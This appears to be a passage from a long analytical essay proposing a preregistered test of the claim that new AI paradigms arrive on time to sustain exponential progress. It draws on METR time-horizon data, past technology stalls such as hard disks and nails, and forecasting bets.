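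| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |

The 25% figures support Alexander's argument that a new paradigm could come soon. But a deadline has to be a date by which the believer confidently expects one, and the rule gives 90% confidence in a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer only after 81 years.

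The rule also predicts a longer wait the longer we go without a breakthrough, so under the rule a breakthrough can never be overdue. In 2026, the rule gives even odds of a new breakthrough by 2035. If none has arrived by then, the last one will be 18 years old and the even-odds date will move to 2053.

Astral Codex Ten calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems can increasingly contribute. Companies have also built the computing capacity that a new method would need, whereas much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. These are good reasons to expect a shorter wait, but they don't establish how much shorter. The rule is also a very weak upper bound, because it leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

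Another reason not to apply the rule to a stall is that the rule is meant for an observer who arrives at an arbitrary moment. In the companion essay on S-curves, Astral Codex Ten explains the rule with a walker who comes across a geyser and knows only when it last erupted. A stall is not an arbitrary moment, because it gives companies a reason to move money and staff to other methods, which could make a successor more likely than it was the year before.

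The forecast of "a few months of confusion" after a stall is far more useful than the waiting-time rule. It estimates how long companies need to find a working method among existing proposals, while the rule estimates how long the next great discovery will take. The resulting numbers are very different, since the rule, counting from the transformer, gives only an 8% chance of a breakthrough within nine months.

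A nine-month limit is a generous reading of "a few months" and makes the outcome informative. If a believer gives a recovery within nine months a 90% chance and a sceptic gives it 30%, a recovery in that time favours the believer's view by three to one, and a failure to recover favours the sceptic's by seven to one (70% against 10%).

### Gaps in other technologies

Past technologies can show whether such a limit would be easy to meet. People tend to study famous stalls, so the cases here show how long a gap can last but not how often long gaps occur.

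Hard disks are the most instructive case because engineers knew which technology would come next. Progress is usually measured by areal density, the number of bits that fit into a square inch of disk. It grew by about 40% a year for decades. In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported that disks were nearing a limit because the magnetised spots were becoming too small to stay stable. To solve this, Mark Kryder's team at the disk maker Seagate was reviving an older idea, perpendicular recording. The new technology arrived in time, and fast growth continued until about 2010.

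The next one, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), did not. HAMR briefly heats each spot while writing to it, so makers can use more stable materials. RCA engineers filed a patent on the principle in 1954. According to *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), a blog post on the industry's forecasts, Seagate planned in 2008 for HAMR to take over from about 2009. By 2013 no company had shipped it, and Seagate was aiming for 2014 and its rival Western Digital for 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves* reports that in 2017 Western Digital promised drives with a competing method for 2019.

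The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* dates the first samples for selected customers to 2022 and describes drives as shipping in 2023. By then, storage density had grown by less than 10% a year for about thirteen years. It rose from one terabit per square inch in 2014 to about 1.2 in 2023, whereas at the earlier rate it would have grown about twentyfold.

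Even the arrival of HAMR may not end the gap for long. SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, published a road map from its developer conference that shows about 4 terabits per square inch in 2028, 6 in 2032, 8 in 2036 and 10 in 2040. After 2028, density would grow 11% a year at first and 6% a year by the end, below the 25% a year that equals two thirds of the old slope.

The disk-drive case is evidence against the idea that a known successor and a strong commercial motive are enough to prevent a long gap. The comparison with AI is imperfect because disk makers had to learn to mass-produce a difficult new device, while an AI company can try a new training method on chips it already owns. This difference is a reason to expect shorter gaps in AI and to hold proponents of the exponential-progress claim to a shorter limit.

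Hard disks also show why the parties have to fix L beforehand. If the growth phase began with the first disk drive in 1956, it lasted 54 years, and the formula would permit a gap of 13.5 years with 80% of the slope kept. HAMR drives shipped just within that time. If the growth phase began with the changeover to perpendicular recording in about 2005, it lasted five years, and the limit would be 15 months. The shorter period is the right one, because L is meant to be how long a single paradigm provides growth.

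Nails went through the same process even more slowly. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) tracks their price relative to other consumer goods. Blacksmiths forged nails by hand until about 1820. Nails cut by machine from metal strips then dominated until wire nails took over around 1890. The real price fell quickly from the early 1820s to 1860, hardly changed for two decades, and fell quickly again from the early 1880s to about 1930.

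A 20-year gap after a 40-year growth phase reduces the average slope to two thirds of the growth phase's slope. Nails would therefore have just passed with q at two thirds, but failed with q at 80%, which would have allowed a gap of at most ten years. The real price of nails has risen since the 1930s, so the second gap has lasted about nine decades.

Part of that rise may come from the data, since American makers switched to specialised nails as imports of basic ones grew. The result also depends on whether the test measures the price of nails or the cost of installed nails. Nail guns, which became common in the 1980s, roughly halved the installed cost, from 7.7 to 3.6 cents per nail in Sichel's example, so a test based only on the price of nails would miss this successor.

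The airspeed record, by contrast, stopped growing, and no new technology has restarted it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956. That year the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat it by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at the earlier pace, and growth then averaged 129 mph a year. So a new generation of technology can also bring much faster growth than the one before. But an SR-71 Blackbird set a record of 2,193 mph on 28 July 1976, and Air Force Materiel Command described it as still standing when the crew met for its fortieth anniversary. The gap is now more than fifty years long. The record is only for jet-powered aeroplanes, so even a faster rocket could not have broken it.

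Sood, James and colleagues more systematically studied 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. Many of the technologies improved in sudden steps separated by flat stretches, so the researchers built a model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of the next step and the time until it comes.

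Across the 25 technologies, the average predicted wait ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, with a median of about 4.5 years. All of these averages were longer than nine months. They measure waits between improvements within one technology, not how long a successor takes, and a market can keep progressing if a rival technology improves in the meantime. Still, they show that years without progress are normal for a single method.

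The researchers also held back the last five years of data and tried to forecast them. The exponential model did badly. In the versions without explanatory variables, its median error was 0.45, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change and 0.20 for Step And Wait. In hindcasts of technology costs, by contrast, exponential trends did fairly well. A product's performance on one measure seems to move in larger jumps than its cost, although a single five-year period is a limited test.

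Two of their findings bear on how long gaps in AI might last. Technologies introduced more recently had shorter waits, which agrees with Alexander's view that growing research effort speeds up progress. But waits were longer and steps smaller when more technologies competed, possibly because they divided a limited supply of money and researchers. The same could happen in AI if a stall led companies to pursue ten proposals at once.

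Magnetic storage had the shortest waits of the 25 technologies. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), a blog post on the study, notes that magnetic storage was an outlier because its path was close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The data ended in 2009, and this steadiest of the technologies began a long stall almost immediately afterward, with no sign of it in the earlier data.

### The AI winters

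The AI winters look like the obvious precedent for a long gap in AI. Alexander's list has no entries between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. That 43-year gap includes both winters and would exceed every limit in the table above.

The chess data that believers cite in reply go back to the 1950s. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that a 1957 program played at about 800 on the standard Elo rating scale, roughly beginner level. Computers took about 49 more years to become better than any human, which works out to an average gain of around 40 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress in the best programs from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress.

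These data are weaker evidence than they look. The series starts in 1984, after the first winter had ended. The rating for 1957 comes from sources that AI Impacts considers unreliable, and an average over 49 years would hide a six-year pause. AI Impacts was also looking for sudden leaps, and finding no large ones doesn't rule out a few flat years. Its description of progress as regular is better evidence, but only for the second winter.

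Even a perfectly smooth chess curve would not show that successor paradigms arrive on time, because chess programs of the period worked mainly by searching through possible moves, and faster computers let them search further. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go and several other computing problems. Grace found fairly smooth improvement on the scale of years. Gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware, so hardware supplied at least half of the progress. She also warned that her examples were probably optimistic, since people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

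More computing power kept improving the play of search-based chess programs, so their paradigm had not stalled and did not yet need a successor. To count the AI winters as a gap, researchers would need a metric for the methods that did stall, measured before, during and after each slump.

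## Writing the test down and ruling out excuses

A usable test combines the rules for the metric, slope and gap with a judge, a publication date and a list of events that would cancel the test. The example here starts on 1 January 2027, and its numbers can be debated only before that date.

### A specimen test

1. *Metric.* METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks that a program can mark, in the version METR published on 20 November 2026.
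2. *Models.* Only models available to the public count, each from its release date. METR has three months after any deadline to publish measurements. If it measures no new model from an agreed list of companies for six months, the clock stops until it does.
3. *Slope.* From 1 January 2027 to 30 September 2030 (45 months), the record doubles at least once every 7 months on average.
4. *Stall.* A stall has begun if the record grows for six months at less than half the required slope of one doubling every 5.6 months.
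5. *Gap.* After a stall, growth returns to the required slope within nine months, not counting the usual interval between records, and stays there for at least six months.
6. *Replacement.* When a leading model's 95% interval extends past the longest task, METR's next version takes over. At least eight models scored on both versions show how to convert the slope.
7. *Judge.* The document names a judge without a stake in the result, and a deputy.
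8. *Publication.* The parties publish the document before the start date. The judge announces a verdict on any gap within three months of the deciding measurement, and the final verdict by 31 December 2030.

The metric clause has to be this specific or people will argue about it later. In *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a play-money prediction market about a slowdown before 2026, a trader had to ask whether the question referred to the 50% or the 80% horizon.

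METR also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the November version, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The specimen leaves out open-ended tasks because their scores depend on human graders. A sceptic who thinks judgment is the ability that matters should object to this before signing.

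The slope clause uses METR's original trend of about one doubling every seven months. The 45 months consist of 36 months of growth and a nine-month gap, so the record has to double every 5.6 months during growth to average one doubling every seven months overall. That growth rate is about 77% of METR's slope since 2023, which makes the clause slightly stricter than a floor of two thirds. The seven-month figure comes from an older suite, but the parties are adopting it for the new one, so neither side can ask to convert it afterwards.

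An average doubling time of 7 months over 45 months means an 86-fold rise. If the record stood at 20 hours on the start date, it would have to reach about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. No existing suite is likely to last that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite released in late January as already nearly saturated. The replacement clause will therefore probably be needed, perhaps several times.

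The stall clause will sometimes give false alarms. At the required slope, the record slightly more than doubles in six months, and a rise of less than 45% counts as a stall. If the measurement error is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, and the errors of successive records have a correlation of 0.5, a record growing at exactly the required slope would look stalled in about one in five six-month periods. A stall should therefore only start the clock, and the judge should confirm it once the shortfall exceeds METR's stated error.

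Even when a threshold is set in advance, someone has to judge whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, where the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. In November 2026 the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that it already had, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

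### Why the gap clause can decide first

Suppose the last record to keep pace comes out in February 2027, and a new record normally arrives every four months. The nine-month limit then runs out in March 2028. If the judge allows four more months for doubt about the dates, a failure is clear by July 2028. The judge can't rule on the slope clause until September 2030, more than two years later, because a late burst of growth could still make up the shortfall.

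The slope clause detects a different failure, growth that is steady but too slow. If the record doubled every nine months throughout, it would never count as stalled, because that is still faster than half the required slope, which is one doubling every 11.2 months. But it would rise only 32-fold in 45 months, far short of 86-fold.

The test has three possible outcomes:

- *Counts against the thesis:* the record misses the average slope, or a confirmed gap exceeds the limit.
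- *Counts for the thesis:* the judge confirms a stall, growth returns in time, and the average slope holds.
- *No test:* the average slope holds and nothing stalled.

If no paradigm stalled, AI kept its pace, but the claim about successors is still untested. Stalls that the judge never confirmed don't test it either. If those stalls counted, every measurement that was low by chance and followed by a normal one would look like a new paradigm successfully taking over.

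### Which rescues are acceptable

A failed test doesn't oblige anyone to abandon the thesis at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos saw a scientific theory as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of additional assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change the belt and keep the core, and they are often right to do so. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the sun. Astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published, but they had accepted the theory long before then.

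Here the core is the claim that successor paradigms arrive on time. The belt includes assumptions about which metric shows progress, how quickly companies release their models and whether they have enough chips.

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, offered a way to tell good changes to a theory from bad ones. A series of theories is progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Newton's theory met this standard when Halley's comet returned where and when Halley had calculated. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event without successfully predicting anything new.

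If the claim fails the test, the failure stays on the record. An explanation for the failure can justify a new test if it predicts something that the critic doesn't expect and that both sides can check. Suppose growth stops for a year and a believer blames late chip deliveries. That explains the stall but predicts nothing. The believer could add that companies with the new chips will return to the required growth rate within six months, while companies still waiting will not. If that prediction is correct, the explanation deserves to be taken seriously.

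The usual rescues then come out as follows.

Neither side may change the metric except through the replacement clause, though sceptics will be tempted to as well. Naam prefers companies' internal data, and finds that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He may be right that internal work is the better measure, but a sceptic who accepts METR's tasks in 2027 can't switch to internal work in 2029 just because the record kept rising. A sceptic might also object that companies can train for the test, since, as *How to game the METR plot* points out, the topics of METR's tasks were public. That objection is acceptable if it comes with a prediction, such as that new models will do much worse on tasks whose topics METR has never disclosed.

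Renaming an old method as new can't close a gap, because a gap is closed only when the metric shows it. Renaming can't support the thesis either, because a recovery counts as support only if ablation or the adjusted slope shows that the supposed successor was needed. The same standard applies to a sceptic who dismisses a real successor as "just more scaling".

Unreleased models don't count. Outsiders can't check them, and even an evaluator with access may not be able to share what it finds. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A believer can still predict that an unreleased model will set a certain record once it is public. The test will count that model if the company releases it before the gap limit expires.

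The public-only rule can miss progress, because companies may hold back their best models for longer than they used to. The public record would then show a stall that did not happen inside the companies and so would not be a flaw in the thesis. The parties have no reliable way to correct for this, so they should treat it as a limit on what the verdict covers.

Extending the deadline creates a new claim. A prediction that growth will return within nine months has failed even if growth returns in month 20. A believer who now prefers 24 months can sign a second test with that limit.

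The parties can blame a failed result on a shortage of inputs only if they listed that shortage beforehand as a condition that voids the test. The adjusted slope may well show that the methods worked as well as before, but it can't change a failure on the raw slope.

### Events that cancel the test

A void condition should be an event that outsiders can verify and that slow progress did not cause. Events in 2026 suggest which conditions to include.

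In June, US export controls forced the withdrawal of AI models that were already public. A record that METR has already measured should stand even if the model is later withdrawn, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo the progress that produced it. If an order stops companies from releasing new models for a few weeks, the judge can pause the test and postpone its end date. If such an order affects at least two leading companies for more than six months, the test should be void.

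Some people have also proposed mandatory waits between model generations. Suppose a new generation normally comes every four months and a law adds a three-month wait during which companies can't work on the next one. If each generation still brings the same gain, a doubling time of 4.3 months becomes 7.5 months, and the slope clause fails because of the law. Such a law should also void the test.

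Governments are more likely to impose waits when AI is improving quickly, so void conditions could cancel mainly the tests that the thesis was about to pass. The completed tests would then make the thesis look worse than it is. The judge should publish the state of the metric on the day a test becomes void, and any gap verdict already reached should stand.

Void conditions also make the forecasts conditional, so a believer's 90% now means 90% if no such law or order intervenes. The parties could ask an AI forecaster for a neutral estimate, since Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But he lists conditional questions among those where their ability is still uncertain.

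A shortage of money is the hardest case. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and a longer slump could leave companies unable to pay for the next paradigm. If investors leave because the current method has disappointed them, that should count against the thesis, even though a believer might say that it assumes normal funding. The thesis often relies on incentives to explain why a successor will arrive. Kurzweil argued that success attracts money, and Astral Codex Ten expects companies to try every available proposal once scaling stops working. Those incentives would have failed just when a successor was needed.

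A banking crisis or a war is different because it could cut off funding while AI was still improving. The test should be void only if funding falls before the stall begins and other industries lose a similar share of their funding. The second condition is needed because investors may hear about disappointing results and cut funding before METR can measure them.

The parties need public figures to decide this. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a bet running to the end of 2026, defines a crash as at least two of three events:

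- OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion.

Thresholds like these are easy to check, but spending on research and computing would be more relevant than revenue for a void condition. A one-third fall in that spending within a year might be a reasonable threshold.

### Scoring a claim that is only probable

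No result can strictly refute a claim that something will probably happen. A believer who gives a recovery within nine months a 90% chance can say after a failure that this was the one time in ten. The test is still useful, because the result can favour one forecast over another.

Suppose a believer gives a 10% chance that a confirmed stall will last longer than the limit, and a critic gives 60%. A failure to recover in time then favours the critic by 6 to 1 (60/10), and a timely recovery favours the believer by 2.25 to 1 (90/40). An observer who started out trusting both forecasts equally would give the believer's a weight of 14% after a failure and 69% after a recovery. If stalls are independent, it takes three recoveries to outweigh one failure, because two favour the believer by only about 5 to 1.

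This method also discourages exaggeration. If the believer claims that failure has only a 1% chance, a recovery counts about 2.5 to 1 in the believer's favor instead of 2.25 to 1, but a failure counts 60 to 1 against the believer instead of 6 to 1.

The critic has to state a number too. Lakatos held that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and a likelihood ratio similarly requires two forecasts to compare. A critic who says only that the believer is overconfident hasn't given a forecast to score.

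The bet between Remmelt and Marcus on an AI crash shows how this works with real forecasts. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%. A crash would favour Remmelt's forecast by about 6 to 1. No crash would favour Marcus's by only about 1.3 to 1 (96/75), because both thought that outcome likely. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is 16.67%. This lies between their estimates, so each expected to gain.

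### Preregistration and public bets

Researchers preregister a study by putting their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public archive before they see the results. The time stamp shows that they did not make up the hypothesis to fit the data. The parties to this test could do the same, and should include the code that calculates slopes and gaps. Running that code on METR's past data first would expose ambiguities before anyone has a reason to exploit them.

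Preregistration can be much less formal. In January 2026, Cotra published a median and a range for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, which is enough for others to score the forecast.

Bets give both sides a reason to read the terms closely. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made with Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level from at least a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of winning.

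Several terms of the bet rule out excuses in advance. The bet names the official data series. It measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. The parties negotiated these terms on X within about two days, so a precise test need not take long to write.

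The bet is weaker on disputes, because the parties will choose a neutral arbiter only if they need one, and by then each side will know which candidate would suit it. Also, only the fast-growth side can win the bet early. The specimen has the opposite imbalance, because a long gap can defeat the thesis early but the thesis can't finally succeed until 2030.

Waiting for years weakens the incentive to bet carefully. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* addresses this with a series of two-year contracts until the final date. The parties to a 45-month test could likewise settle part of the stake at each gap verdict.

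Prediction markets can add estimates from people outside the dispute. In *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders bet on the longest horizon of any model released by the end of that month, with two more months allowed for METR to publish. They could also see the growth rate each answer implied. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, 8 hours meant a doubling time of about 7 months, and 12 hours meant about 5.3 months. Alexander complains that markets often resolve on technicalities in the wording, so a market price is useful only if the question matches the test.

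### The same test for a plateau

Predictions of a plateau can be just as hard to test. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog expected progress to level off by the end of 2025, "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". The date is clear, but if growth continues, the commenter can call whatever caused it a breakthrough. A new breakthrough can't be a void condition, because the two sides disagree about whether one will arrive in time.

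The forecaster can't get a date from the shape of the curve either, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, which is why METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its time horizons. The forecaster therefore has to choose a date for other reasons, such as an expected shortage of training data, and commit to it.

A mirror-image test can keep the specimen's metric, models, judge and void conditions, and replace the claim:

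*A confirmed stall will begin by 31 December 2028, and growth will not return to one doubling every 5.6 months within the following nine months, not counting the usual interval between records.*

The forecast fails if no stall begins by that date or if growth recovers in time. One set of measurements can then score both sides:

| What happens | Stacked S-curve thesis | Plateau forecast |
|---|---|---|
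| No stall, average slope holds | No test | Counts against |
| Stall by the end of 2028, timely recovery, average slope holds | Counts for | Counts against |
| Stall by the end of 2028, no timely recovery | Counts against | Counts for |
| No stall, but growth too slow on average | Counts against | Counts against |

The rules on rescues also apply to forecasts of a plateau. A forecaster who says in 2029 that the plateau has been delayed is making a new forecast. One who says that extra spending has hidden the plateau needs to show this with the adjusted slope. In the last row, both sides are wrong because progress slows, but too gradually to be called a plateau.

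## What the test shows for AI from 2019 to 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. To test the claim, a believer could have registered a prediction that month that the longest horizon would keep doubling every seven months or faster.

Nobody registered that exact test in advance, so running it now means making some choices after the results are known. METR's trend may look like the obvious one to test partly because it kept rising. But METR published the slope and starting point before any of the later models came out.

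### The record against the seven-month line

| Date and model | Seven-month line (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, o3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

Every estimate is above the line, and from GPT-5 onward the lower end of the interval is too. But these figures come from the January 2026 suite, which did not exist when the test would have started. On the original suite, METR put Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. The line on that suite starts at 56 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had reached 2.3 hours by then. Because the lower end of the interval was below the line, a judge using the original suite would have recorded a probable but not certain pass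 in late 2025.

METR's November 2026 update makes the result much clearer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By then, a trend line that doubles every seven months had reached eight hours, a fifth of a 40-hour week. The factor of five is rough because the update uses a new task suite, but the previous change of suite moved estimates by at most 57%, and GPT-6 Astra's estimate would have to fall by 80% to reach the line.

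Going from one hour to 40 in 21 months means doubling every 3.9 months, which is 1.8 times the required slope, so the claim of sustained progress easily passed. A claim of constant exponential growth would have failed with a permitted maximum of 1.5 times the baseline, because growth was too fast. The adjusted reading is undecided because companies don't publish enough about their inputs.

No stall is visible either, although the data are thin for part of 2026. From 8 May, METR warned on its results page that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, so a pause of a few months in the middle of the year could have gone unnoticed. AI more than kept its pace, but without a confirmed stall this period did not test the claim about successors, and the outcome under the specimen's rules is "no test".

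### A rival forecast with two S-curves

The most detailed forecast of a plateau came in February 2026, when Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted S-curves to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Alexander lists this Wharton forecast among the failed predictions that progress would level off. Ge and colleagues read METR's trend as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep growth exponential, which is the stacked S-curve thesis. They wanted to show that a plateau fits the same data about as well.

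The simplest model is a single S-curve. Its estimated inflection point, the halfway mark where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

Their second model splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Because the two terms are multiplied, the same gain in reasoning adds more to a strong base model than to a weak one.

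Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about the product of k S-curves that rise equally fast and pass their halfway marks one after another, at even intervals. Before the first halfway mark, all k curves are growing exponentially, and their product grows k times as fast as any one of them. Each curve soon stops adding to the product's growth after it passes its halfway mark. With three curves, the growth rate falls from three times that of a single curve to two times, then one, then zero. Once the last curve has passed its halfway mark, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold from there.

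On a logarithmic plot, a fixed stack of S-curves therefore gives a line that gradually flattens. The line stays straight only if someone keeps adding curves, and the theorem has no bearing on whether anyone will. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built the plateau into their model by assuming no further breakthroughs.

In the fitted model, base ability passed its halfway mark on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning ability was forecast to pass its halfway mark on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

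The table shows how closely each curve matched the data used to fit it. The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two S-curves, multiplied | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines), multiplied | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials, multiplied | 2,875 | 54 |

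Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into this ranking. They had too few AI models to hold any back for checking the fits, their two-part curves have more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and the methods minimised different kinds of error. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, whereas the single S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, the same measure used in the table. Even a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds adds almost nothing to the total in minutes, so the newest few models largely determine the result.

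The last row shows that the ranking means little. The model that multiplies two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as the special case in which reasoning adds nothing, so it should be able to match METR's error. Its error was eight times as large because the fitting procedure was not designed to minimise it.

Later models exceeded the single S-curve's ceiling almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Near that point, METR had measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July on the original suite, which puts the ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and reached 4.8 hours on the same suite. METR had posted that result seven weeks before the date on the paper. Eleven days after that date, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

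The model with two S-curves is harder to score because it nearly matches METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until July 2026. Opus 4.6 was far above both forecasts. In July, METR's exponential stood at about five hours. By the S-curve model's own dates, reasoning was then about halfway to its ceiling and could add roughly one more doubling. That implies a plateau near ten hours, whereas METR reported a working week in November.

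These misses refute the fitted dates and ceilings, but not the idea that AI progress is a product of S-curves, because a later halfway mark for reasoning, or a third curve, would fit the new data. Anyone who makes either change now is adjusting the model after seeing the data and needs to commit to a new date. Ge and colleagues also said they were trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

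The misses don't confirm the claim about successors either. Growth may have exceeded the forecast because a new paradigm arrived, or because training models to reason could produce more progress than anyone could tell from 15 data points.

### Other forecasts with dates

Cotra gave one of the few forecasts with both a number and a date. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's five hours and applied the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours. She then raised the figure because growth might have sped up. If the record is now about 40 hours, her median was 0.7 doublings too low, which is less than three months of progress at the latest rate. A forecast based on the long-run trend alone would have been more than one doubling too low.

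Another forecast from that month, that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade in 2026 or 2027, is still unresolved. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November, with no sign of a slowdown, so the outcome depends on 2027. If growth stays fast, the forecast of a slowdown will have failed, but its explanation may still be right, because gains from reinforcement learning could be shrinking while something else makes up for them.

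Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, judged in 2025 that software horizons were on or somewhat above their trend. He took this as evidence for fairly fast progress over a longer period and against a curve that leveled off soon after GPT-4. That view has held up, although it is hard to score because he gave no number. He thought progress might slow if companies kept applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models that had stopped improving. At OpenAI, at least, pretrained models began to improve again in 2026.

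### Did pretraining stall before reasoning models took over?

The best candidate for a handover between paradigms is the move from scaling up pretraining to training models to reason, which became public with o1-preview in September 2024. This move tests the thesis only if the metric stalled first.

METR's estimates contain a slow stretch, but it starts well before late 2024. On the January 2026 task suite, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had a horizon of five or six minutes, depending on the software METR used to run the tasks. That is one doubling every 18 to 27 months. At one doubling every seven months, the record would have reached 14 minutes, which is above the upper end of GPT-4o's interval, 10 or 12 minutes. If the test required only two thirds of that rate, the target would have been just under nine minutes, which is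 inside the interval.

Growth then returned quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of an hour nine months after GPT-4o. Growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore averaged one doubling every 5.7 months, so a test of the average alone would have shown nothing unusual.

The length of the gap depends on which model ended it. Ge and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, among the record-setting models. If the recovery started with that model, the gap lasted 15 months, or 11 after subtracting the usual four months between records. If it started with o1-preview, the gap lasted 18 months, or 14 after the subtraction. Both adjusted gaps would exceed a nine-month limit, but only the second would still exceed it if a date moved by one record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also not a reasoning model, so in the first case the supposed successor paradigm did not start the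 recovery.

The task suite does not explain the pause. Task difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons should have grown unusually easily in that range. That easy growth may have exaggerated the rebound. The ECI rose at about half its later rate until April 2024, although a straight line through several years of scores can hide a pause. Nobody could have registered a test in 2023 because METR had not yet invented the metric. The pause is the closest thing to a real stall in the record, and it is fairest to call the result undecided.

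The evidence that reasoning mattered once it arrived is better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. This comparison resembles an ablation because the two models' pretraining was about equally good. But Epoch AI warns that, within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models did more computation per answer.

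The dates don't match closely either. Epoch AI puts the ECI's 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a 40% acceleration of METR's horizons in October 2024. An index built from a fourth benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

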